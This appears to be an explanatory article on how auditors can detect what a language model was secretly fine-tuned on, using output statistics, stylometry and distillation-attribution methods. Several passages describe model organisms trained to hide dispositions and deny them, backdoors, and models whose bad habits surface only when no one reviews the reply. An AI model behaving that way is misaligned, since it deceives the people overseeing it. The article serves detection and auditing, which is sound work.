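# Can the style of a language model's outputs reveal what it was secretly fine-tuned on?

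## What fine-tuning can hide and what an auditor can see

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, to give a model a company's house style, or to make it better at law or programming. The finished model contains no record of that data. Two models may give nearly the same replies even though someone fine-tuned one of them on a competitor's outputs, on bad medical advice, or on examples that teach it to act differently when a certain phrase appears.

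An auditor is a person or program trying to find out what a suspect model was fine-tuned on. One approach borrows from stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, which scholars use to work out who wrote anonymous texts. This might work because training on a narrow set of texts tends to change a model's wording even in replies unrelated to those texts. How much the auditor can learn depends on what traces the fine-tuning left and how much of the model the auditor is allowed to examine.

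### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling).

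Suppose a model has to continue the words "For dessert I suggest" and, for simplicity, has only four possible next tokens. Suppose also that fine-tuning on documents about baking raises one token's logit by 0.7 and leaves the other three unchanged.

| Next token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 2.0 | 0.53 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| cake | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 0.33 |
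| cheese | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| yoghurt | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.0 | 0.06 |

Under greedy decoding, the model answers "fruit" both before and after the training, so an auditor learns nothing from the answer. Under sampling, a hundred repeats would produce "cake" about 20 times before the training and 33 times after it. Each count would vary by four or five by chance, so the change is only just visible. An auditor with access to both models' logits can see the change with a single query.

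Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when one token is certain and 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely. Here it rises from 1.16 to 1.19, a change few people would notice. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For the one-word text "cake", it falls from 5.1 to 3.0.

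Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero for identical distributions. It is 0.049 with the new distribution as $P$ and the old one as $Q$, and 0.044 with the two swapped, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing its direction.

### How training moves the scores

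Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Many people instead use methods that train far fewer numbers. In *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) left each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trained only an add-on, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size used in OpenAI's GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 4 hold about 98,000 between them. The whole add-on for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for the model. A developer can also add $BA$ into $W_0$ before release, which leaves the model's size and speed exactly as they were.

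An auditor can sometimes detect the fine-tuning method from the weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA tends to create "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in a weight matrix that resemble none of the original ones, while full fine-tuning does not. This sign is unreliable, since one LoRA add-on of very high rank (2,048) had no intruder dimensions, and it reveals only the training method, not the data.

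For someone reading outputs, the training objective probably matters more. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given texts token by token, while reinforcement learning has it write its own answers and reinforces the ones that score well. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much ordinary chat training changes a model's outputs. They took a chat model's replies and checked where each token ranked in the original model's predictions. The chat model's token was the original model's top prediction at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

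*The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the same test to models trained on synthetic reasoning problems. After supervised training, the model's first choice matched the original's at 78.9% of positions and fell outside the original's top three at 5.5%. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 95.1% and 0.2%, and the KL divergence from the starting model stayed below 0.004, less than a tenth of the figure in the dessert example. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions instead of ranks and finds the same contrast. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under one reinforcement-learning recipe and at more than 98% under a stricter one, while supervised training changed far more.

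So a style-based test should detect supervised fine-tuning much more easily. But a few changed words can make a large difference. Meng and colleagues recovered the trained model's gains in mathematics by inserting a small share of its tokens into the original model's answers.

### Style, content and leakage

Style covers word frequencies, the length of sentences and replies, and formatting such as headings and lists. Content is what a reply asserts, recommends or leaves out. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, most of the tokens that changed were stylistic ("However", "Thank", "Remember"), while factual words mostly stayed the same. In *The Imitation Game*, the tokens that changed under supervised training included "requested", "allowed" and "grid", which are typical of exercise sheets. Fine-tuning therefore shows first in style, whether or not it is innocent, so an auditor can't conclude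 from a changed style alone that a model was secretly trained on something.

Why should lessons about cake affect a reply about tax? The two share weights, and a training step that changes the weights for one prompt changes them for all. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula for this, from work by Ren and Sutherland. After one small training step on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the log-probabilities at some other prompt $x'$ change by roughly

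$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal{G}$ is the slope of the training error with respect to the logits at $x$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. If it were zero for every pair of unrelated prompts, training on one prompt would not change the model's outputs on unrelated ones.

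Narrow training data makes the leak worse. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue that when every training document is about cake, a model can lower its training error by favouring cake whatever the prompt. They tested this on activations, the internal numbers a model computes while it processes a text. The researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's along the one direction that represented this constant bias. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect from overfitting.

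An auditor can also see this bias from outside the model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model trained on baking documents may assign the token "cake" a higher probability in unrelated contexts. But the effect depends on how narrow the training data is. Minder and colleagues weakened it substantially by adding one web document for every ten training documents, and broad chat training left little or no such trace.

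### Four things to find, four questions

Fine-tuning can hide four kinds of things. The first is the source of the training text, such as another model's outputs (training on these is called distillation). The second is the subject of the text, such as baking or medicine. The third is a disposition, a lasting tendency such as flattery or risk-taking. The fourth is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

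- *Which model is this?* The source of the training text belongs here, along with plain mislabelling. Finlayson (2026), in the lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, gave the example of Reflection 70B, which its maker announced in September 2024 as the world's top open-source model. Three days later a user alleged that the online version was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an added prompt and a filter that deleted the word "claude".
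- *Has it changed?* This asks only for a yes or no, and any of the four secrets could produce a yes. So could a routine update.
- *What changed?* The answer is a description of the subject or the disposition.
- *Does something stay silent until triggered?* Backdoors belong here, and so do dispositions that surface only in rare situations.

To test whether a method can answer any of these questions, researchers need model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them, made with rank-64 LoRA adapters. Each has one of 14 dispositions and was further trained not to admit it. Some dispositions, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many ordinary replies, while a secret loyalty to a country may show only in conversations about geopolitics.

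Model organisms are often trained narrowly, and the leak makes narrow training easier to detect. A method that does well on them may therefore do worse on a commercial model with a varied training history.

### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access lets the auditor send prompts and read replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the weights and activations and lets the auditor train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code and training data. These definitions vary between papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, includes probabilities and logits in the ordinary query interface. White-box access normally excludes the training data, as *From Transparency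 to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, so an auditor can have all of a model's weights and still have to infer what it was trained on.

| The auditor has | Which model is this? | Has it changed? | What changed? | Does something stay silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | Often, with samples from the candidates | Yes, with earlier replies and many repeats | Whatever shows in ordinary replies | Only by hitting the trigger |
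| Token probabilities or logits | Often, from fewer queries | Yes, from fewer queries | Often the subject | Occasional hints |
| Weights and activations | Often, by comparing weights | Yes, by subtraction | Subject and some dispositions | A wider search, no guarantee |
| Training data | The source, if the records name it | Yes | Yes, by reading it | Yes, if the auditor spots the trigger examples |

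Most of the entries for probabilities, weights and activations assume a reference model, which is a trusted model to compare the suspect with, ideally the one it started from. A more distant ancestor can also work. Minder and colleagues compared some of their fine-tuned models with the raw model from before chat training, and their automated investigator identified the training subject about as well as it did with the closer reference. Comparing logits token by token requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

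Some commercial services let users train a model further without seeing its weights, and an auditor can use this access to test for hidden behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five model organisms, each with a bad habit that surfaced only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the reply. Each had a control model without the habit. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish the organisms from the controls. The researchers then trained 5% of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the habit, and in all five pairs the organism learned it faster than the control. To use this method, an auditor has to guess the habit but doesn't need to know what triggers it.

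More access to a model does not reliably improve an audit. In the *AuditBench* trials, an automated investigator with ordinary chat access identified the hidden disposition in 35.5% of runs, counting a run as a success if any of ten guesses was right. The most helpful tool, a second model that wrote many varied text openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%, and no tool that read activations did as well. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) gave a lie detector access to large language models one layer at a time, and only the first hidden layer made a crucial difference. Their result concerns lie detection, so it applies loosely at best to detecting fine-tuning.

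### Scoring a detector

Goyal and colleagues scored their lie detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a detector of altered models, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) derived a formula that predicts which layers of a LoRA-trained model contain intruder dimensions. Its AUROC averaged 0.89, meaning that given one layer with an intruder dimension and one without, it ranks them correctly about 89% of the time.

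AUROC measures how well a detector ranks models, but an auditor also needs a cut-off score to decide which models to accuse. The false-positive rate is the share of unaltered or harmlessly altered models that the detector wrongly flags at that cut-off. For example, wrongly flagging 10 of 200 such models gives a rate of 5%. Lowering the cut-off to catch more altered models can raise this rate but never reduce it, and the AUROC stays the same. The false-positive test should include harmlessly altered models because almost every model on the market has been through chat training, and a detector tested only on unaltered models may be detecting that training rather than the secret fine-tuning.

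## Identifying which model wrote a text

Scholars attributed unsigned texts to people long before language models existed, and much of their method carries over to models. Its main weakness, which also carries over, is that most attribution tests pick the best match from a list of candidates even when the real author isn't on the list.

### Function words and Burrows's Delta

The standard test case for authorship attribution is the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 under a shared pseudonym. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written twelve of them. Crude measures could not separate the two men, whose sentences averaged 34.59 and 34.55 words, according to a stylometry tutorial by Laramée (2018). In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often each man used common words such as "may", "also",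 "an" and "his", and attributed all twelve essays to Madison. They put the odds in his favor at 100 to 1 even for the essay with the weakest evidence, though some later studies suggest that the two men wrote more of the papers together than previously thought.

Many of these are function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that hold a sentence together. Writers need them whatever the subject and choose them mostly without thinking, so the rate of "the" or "of" is better evidence of who wrote an essay than a word like "bank", which shows that the essay is about finance.

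In 2002 John Burrows turned this into a general measure, now known as Burrows's Delta, that compares one disputed text with many candidates at once. The analyst takes the $n$ most frequent words in all the candidates' texts and works out how often each candidate uses each word. For word $i$, these rates have a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. A rate $f_i$ then becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the mean:

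$$z_i = \frac{f_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the disputed text $T$ and those of a candidate $C$:

$$\Delta(T, C) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| z_i(T) - z_i(C) \right|$$

Without the z-scores, the three or four most common words would outweigh the rest. Suppose an auditor measures how often three words appear in replies from a suspect model and from two candidates.

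| Word | Suspect | Candidate A | Candidate B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| of | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| and | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Mean gap (Delta)** | | | | **0.17** | **1.10** |

The suspect is much closer to A, but real cases are rarely so clear. Laramée ran Delta with 30 words on *Federalist* 64, which historians agree is Jay's. Jay was closest, at 1.535, but the twelve disputed essays, taken together, scored 1.537 and Madison 1.609. The method picked the right author by a margin of only 0.002 or 0.003, which the ranking alone doesn't show. Laramée advises changing the number of words slightly and checking whether the closest match changes. If it does, the test provides no meaningful evidence.

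Differences in genre can also be mistaken for differences between authors. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, an early trial of the method, raised the question of whether researchers should compare only texts with the same point of view. An auditor of language models can control for such differences more easily than a historian can, by sending the suspect model and every candidate the same prompts.

### Treating models as authors

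McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) applied the older approach to models almost unchanged in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*. They counted short runs of words, characters and parts of speech, and gave the counts to a simple decision-tree classifier. On texts by humans, ChatGPT and Google's Flan-T5, the classifier reached an average F1 of 0.94. F1 combines precision (the share of texts credited to a source that really came from it) with recall (the share of the source's texts that the classifier found), and equals 1 only when both are perfect.

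In a larger study, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (February 2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues compared five commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They also compared four small chat models with public weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and the raw versions of those four from before chat training. The chat models answered prompts from UltraChat, a collection of mostly synthetic conversations, and the raw models continued passages of web text. As a classifier, the researchers fine-tuned a language model to read one text and output the name of its source, using 10,000 texts from each model for training and 1,000 for testing.

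The classifier named the right commercial model for 97.1% of test replies, where guessing would get 20%. It scored 96.3% on the four small chat models and 87.3% on their base versions, where guessing would get 25%. Accuracy stayed between 88% and 99% when the classifier was trained on the small chat models' replies to one collection of prompts and tested on their replies to another, so it had not just memorised the prompts. Asking those models for a single short paragraph lowered accuracy only to 93.0%, and asking for plain text without formatting lowered it to 91.4%. The classifier was still right about 50% of the time when it saw only the first token of a chat model's reply.

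To find out where the signal lay, the researchers altered the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier read | Five commercial models (chance 20%) | Four raw models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
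| Formatting only | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Shuffling the words in a text destroys its grammar and argument but keeps its word counts, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy on the commercial models by only about eight points. A simple statistical model using only single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" noticeably less than the other four models. Mosteller and Wallace used the frequency of similarly common words to attribute the disputed Federalist Papers. The models also had favourite phrases, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

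Accuracy stayed above 90% after paraphrase and translation, which replace most of those words, so the models also differ in what they include and how much detail they give. When the researchers asked a language model to describe the differences, it reported that ChatGPT favoured detailed explanation while Claude kept to the main points. A summary removes much of that detail, which is consistent with the drop in accuracy to 58.1%.

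Sampling settings left far less trace. The researchers took replies from a single Llama model under four common methods of choosing the next token and tried to tell each pair of methods apart. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, against 50% for guessing. When they tried to distinguish five temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice is), accuracy was 37.9%, against 20% for guessing. This is useful to an auditor because a harmless change of settings is unlikely to look like a change of model.

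Newer versions have since replaced all five commercial models in that study. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested some of these successors under tighter constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large acted as analysts in a system that assesses political statements. The system gave them all the same instructions and withheld their identities. Dietrich collected five analyses of each of 55 statements from each model and trained a small classifier on them. It scored an F1 of 0.978 on 24 new statements, and training on only about 440 texts gave nearly the same result. The models evidently keep much of their individual style even with a fixed role and a shared format. GPT-5.2, for example, used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" almost without variation.

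Asking a chat model to identify the source is less reliable. In Dietrich's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.705 when given only a list of four names and 0.996 when given 40 labelled examples. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.387 with the same number of examples.

### Editing and rewriting

Some habits are common to nearly all models, so they can't help identify which model wrote a text. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 simple features in about 45,000 texts by people and by eight open models, across five kinds of writing. Two features separated AI-generated from human text almost everywhere: lexical diversity, which is high when a text seldom repeats its words, and entropy, which here measures how evenly a text uses its vocabulary (the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is a different quantity). AI-generated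 text scored higher on both. A classifier using all 14 features was right 91.7% of the time overall, but only 79.5% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The importance of most other features varied with the model and the kind of writing, and an auditor has to use this variation to identify a particular model.

Text that a model has only edited differs from text it has generated. Shan and colleagues had three models edit human writing in 31 ways, from correcting grammar to adding detail. By far the largest effect of editing was to reduce the share of content words. It also lowered entropy and raised lexical diversity, though only slightly for the latter. The 14 features separated edited text very well from generated text (an AUROC of 0.98) but much less well from human writing (0.80). An auditor who samples documents that people polished with a model is therefore studying text quite different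 from the model's own replies.

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) found that when a language model rewrites a text, in many cases almost nothing of the original writer's style survives that stylometry can use. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories of about 244 words. Van Nuenen used character patterns and word length to check whether each rewrite was closer to its own original than to the other 299. With a plain request to improve the story, this was true of 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by chance. Burrows's Delta gave similar results of 15.7%, 2.3% and 0.3%. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the stylistic changes by about a third, though most features still moved in the same direction.

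The use of function words changed in opposite directions in the two 2026 studies. Function words became rarer in van Nuenen's rewrites, but their share rose in the experiments by Shan and colleagues as the share of content words fell. The studies used different texts, prompts and models, so each result may be right for its own setting, but no single feature seems reliable as a general sign of AI editing.

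Sun and colleagues' classifier could still identify the source model for 91.4% of paraphrased replies, while in Van Nuenen's study a rewritten human story usually could not be matched to its original. However, the two tasks were very different. Sun and colleagues had five candidate models and thousands of paraphrased examples from each, so their classifier could learn whatever survives paraphrasing. Van Nuenen had 300 candidates, one short text from each, and no rewritten examples to learn from.

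Another difference is that the 2025 classifier could use content, which van Nuenen's measures of style largely ignored. In a separate check of similarity in meaning, van Nuenen's rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 against their originals, while random pairs of stories scored 0.22. A program that compared meaning would therefore probably have found most of the originals.

Rewriting also seems to move different people's texts towards a common style. In Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, 16 models received the first 500 words of a human text and had to continue it in the same style. Most shifted in similar directions, for instance from an involved, conversational style to a more informational one, but by different amounts, and a few matched the original style closely. If rewriting has the same effect, it would remove many of the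 differences between people's writing but change model-written text less, because that text would already be close to the common style. This explanation fits both results, though neither experiment tested it.

For an auditor, the most important detail of the 2025 study is that it retrained the classifier on paraphrased text. Its figures therefore show that information about the source survives a paraphrase, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary replies will work on paraphrased ones. McGovern and colleagues trained a detector of machine text on word, character and part-of-speech counts, and a paraphrasing program cut its F1 from 0.992 to 0.761. In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) translated texts into French and back before giving them to an existing classifier that distinguishes eight models. Its accuracy fell by 4 points for the least affected model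 and by 17 for the most affected. An auditor who suspects that a service rewrites its model's replies should rewrite the candidates' replies in a similar way before training the classifier. None of these tests involved a supplier who deliberately imitated another model's style, which is a harder problem.

### Whether family traits survive fine-tuning

An auditor may want to know which well-known model a suspect model was fine-tuned from. Unmodified models from the same family often write alike. McGovern and colleagues found that Llama models of different sizes used parts of speech in very similar proportions, although the BigScience models differed markedly from one another. In a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, a classifier correctly identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a text 59.8% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing but far below its accuracy on models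 from different families.

Chat training can make a model write quite differently from the base model it started as. McGovern and colleagues found that it changed the proportions of parts of speech in models' writing, even when the architecture stayed the same. Sun and colleagues could tell the base version of a Qwen model from its chat version 96.8% of the time.

A fine-tuned model's style depends heavily on the text used for fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned raw Llama and raw Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They also trained two copies of one raw Qwen model, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. In these experiments, the fine-tuning data influenced the recognisable style more than the starting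 weights did.

Classifiers' mistakes show the same pattern in models that other people built. Alpaca is a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Rao and colleagues found that their classifiers frequently mistook Alpaca for text-davinci-003 or GPT-3.5. The classifiers also tended to confuse GPT-3.5 with Vicuna, another model built on Llama, whose training data included many ChatGPT replies. They easily mistook Llama without fine-tuning for OPT, an older base model from Meta. These confusions followed the origin of the training text, so an auditor who gets the label "GPT-3.5" from a classifier may have identified the model that generated the fine-tuning data rather than the base model.

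A fine-tuned model's text still contains traces of the original model, at least when the fine-tuning text was written by humans. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomHunter*, fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral on academic abstracts and on answers to questions. They then ran the resulting models' texts through the three original models and recorded the probability each original gave to each successive token. An auditor using this method needs the weights of the possible original models, but only text from the fine-tuned model.

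Models from the same family mostly produced similar lists of probabilities, but the original Gemma scored closer to the Mistral models than to its own fine-tuned versions. A detector trained on these lists told machine text from human text with an F1 above 96%, even for models fine-tuned on a subject new to the detector. It was much worse at naming the family. F1 for a single family ranged from 47.6% to 97.8%, and the average over the three ranged from 61% to 81%, depending on the kind of text and the fine-tuning method. This is better than guessing among three families, but Shi and colleagues rate the family predictions as moderate.

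Fine-tuning sometimes, but not always, removes the signs of which family a model belongs to. Training on ordinary human prose seems to leave the parent model's probabilities recognisable much of the time. Training on another model's replies can mask the parent's style with that of the model that wrote them, the teacher. An auditor who has only the text may then be unable to tell whether a classifier has identified the parent or the teacher.

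### When the true source is not on the list

Suppose the auditor had left candidate A out of the worked example above, perhaps because they never thought of it. Delta would then attribute the text to candidate B, the only one left, with a score of 1.10. Neural classifiers have the same limitation. They end in a softmax over a fixed list of sources, so the probabilities add up to 100% even when the text came from none of them. Researchers call this a closed-set test, and its published accuracy applies only to texts from the sources in the set.

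Sun and colleagues tested how a classifier labels text from a model it was not trained on. Using the five commercial models and Microsoft's Phi-4, they left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other five, and gave it replies from the one left out. When that was Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of the replies to ChatGPT. Testing more replies would not correct the error, because about 83 in every 100 would still be attributed to ChatGPT, and the larger sample would make the wrong answer look more certain.

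The same experiment assigned 76.0% of DeepSeek's replies and 55.9% of ChatGPT's to Phi-4. This shows which of five models DeepSeek most resembles, but it can't show that DeepSeek is Phi-4 or settle the dispute over whether DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Two models may resemble each other because one learned from the other, both learned from a third, or they trained on similar data.

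One remedy is to add a category for unknown sources. Dietrich's classifier had one and scored an F1 of 0.951 on it. But the "unknown" texts came from the same two models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, in both training and testing. The score therefore shows that the classifier can recognise those two models under a shared label, but not whether it would reject models absent from its training data. Shi and colleagues added an "others" category to their detector in much the same way and tested it on two commercial models that were also in its training data.

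McGovern and colleagues found that detectors of machine text caught a significantly smaller share of texts from a model absent from their training data. A change of subject matter had no such effect. The detectors only had to distinguish machine text from human text, which is easier than identifying which model wrote a text.

An auditor can set a limit on Delta, or on a classifier's confidence, and decline to name a source when the best match doesn't meet it. The limit has to be based on texts of known origin, since a Delta of 1.10 may be large for one set of words and ordinary for another. Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter's impostor method for human authorship, which Laramée describes briefly, tests whether two texts share an author by placing them among texts from people who certainly did not write them. For models, the auditor could add replies from many unsuspected systems, especially close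 relatives of the claimed source, and see whether the claimed source is still the closest match. The test could still give the wrong answer if the true source is a relative missing from the comparison. To estimate how often that would happen, the auditor can leave out each known model in turn, as Sun and colleagues did, and count how many of its replies the test assigns to another model.

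## Telling whether a model was trained on another model's outputs

A classifier may identify the teacher that a suspect model learned from, as it often did with Alpaca. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones without objection, but disputes arise when the teacher belongs to a competitor whose terms forbid distillation.

### How a student picks up its teacher's phrasing

A developer who distils a model usually collects the teacher's replies and runs supervised fine-tuning on them. Suppose the teacher draws its next token from a distribution $P$ and the student's distribution is $Q$. Averaged over many examples, the student's training error at that position is

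$$-\sum_i P_i \ln Q_i = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the teacher's choices. The student has no influence on $H(P)$, so training can lower the error only by moving $Q$ towards $P$. If the teacher opens 30% of its replies with "Certainly" and the student 2%, training pushes the student towards 30%, although the word makes no answer more correct. The student learns the teacher's phrasing along with its skills.

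Identifying the teacher from the student's text is harder than this suggests. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on text from five larger models. Comparing a student's wording with each teacher's was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.52. Choosing the teacher that best predicted the student's text, as measured by perplexity, also failed. Google's Gemma 2, for example, predicted its own student's summaries badly.

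Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its part-of-speech tag and trained a classifier on the 50 most common four-tag sequences in the teachers' texts. The classifier identified the right teacher from the students' texts 51% to 71% of the time on seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier using sequences of one to four words scored 44% to 68%, so grammar had only a modest advantage.

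Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed the idea into a method called SCOUT, which can also decline to name a teacher. It counts runs of three to five parts of speech and averages them into a profile for each candidate teacher $T$. It then measures the distance $\delta_i(S,T)$ between that profile and the suspect's reply to prompt $i$, and rescales it much as Burrows's Delta rescales word rates:

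$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{\sigma(T)} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\delta_i(S,T) - \mu_i(T)\right]$$

Here $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance of the other candidates' replies from $T$'s profile, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances. A low $Z$ means the suspect is closer to $T$ than the other candidates usually are. SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest $Z$ and abstains if the second-lowest $Z$ is too close to it.

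The Chinese company DeepSeek has openly distilled its reasoning model R1 into small Qwen models, which other groups then trained further. Using only the models' replies, SCOUT picked R1 out of ten candidates for all twelve of the descendants that Jang and colleagues tested. It did not pick R1 for the two Qwen models from before the distillation. In a controlled experiment, SCOUT identified the teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT did not pick a teacher for any of the 38 students.

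That handles the problem of the missing candidate much better than a forced choice does. But adding close relatives of the teacher to the list sharply reduced SCOUT's accuracy, and further supervised training could make an earlier teacher impossible to recover. Failing to find a teacher therefore doesn't show that there wasn't one.

### Slop profiles and family trees

Sam Paech, who maintains a set of writing tests called EQ-Bench, looks at vocabulary instead. Paech calls words and phrases that models use far too often "slop." *Antislop* (Paech et al., 2026) found that some appear over 1,000 times more often in model output than in human writing.

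Slop forensics, the method in Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit*, starts by prompting every model for the same kinds of stories. The software counts single words, pairs and triples, ignoring numbers and common words such as "the" and "and". The most over-used items, such as "barely whisper" or "heart pounding chest", form the model's slop profile. Burrows, by contrast, kept the common words because they depend least on the subject. Paech can drop them because all the models write from the same prompts.

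The next step turns each profile into a row of ones and zeros that records whether a given item is on the model's list. PHYLIP, a program that biologists use to infer evolutionary trees, then treats the models as species and the items as inherited traits. It looks for the tree that explains the rows with the fewest gains and losses, a principle called parsimony. Here is an invented example with four models:

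| Item | Suspect | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| suddenly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| barely whisper | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| heart pounding chest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Elara | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A tree that pairs the suspect with A, and B with C, needs five changes: one for each of the first three items and two for "Elara". Pairing the suspect with B needs seven changes and pairing it with C needs eight, so the program puts the suspect next to A.

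In a biological tree, each species is assumed to have one line of ancestors. A distilled model has at least two: the weights it started from and the text it learned from. A tree cannot show both. Closeness on the tree also doesn't reveal which model learned from the other, and the program places the suspected model somewhere even if its real teacher is missing from the tree. Coding each item as a one or a zero also discards how often each model uses it.

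### The DeepSeek dispute

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the media soon reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on their models' outputs. Copyleaks, which makes tools for detecting AI-written text, tested this suspicion with three classifiers trained on text from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. It accepted a label only if all three agreed. Tech.co's *Study* reports that the classifiers labeled 74.2% of R1's texts as OpenAI's, but disagreed on 99.3% of texts from Microsoft's Phi-4. Copyleaks reported a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

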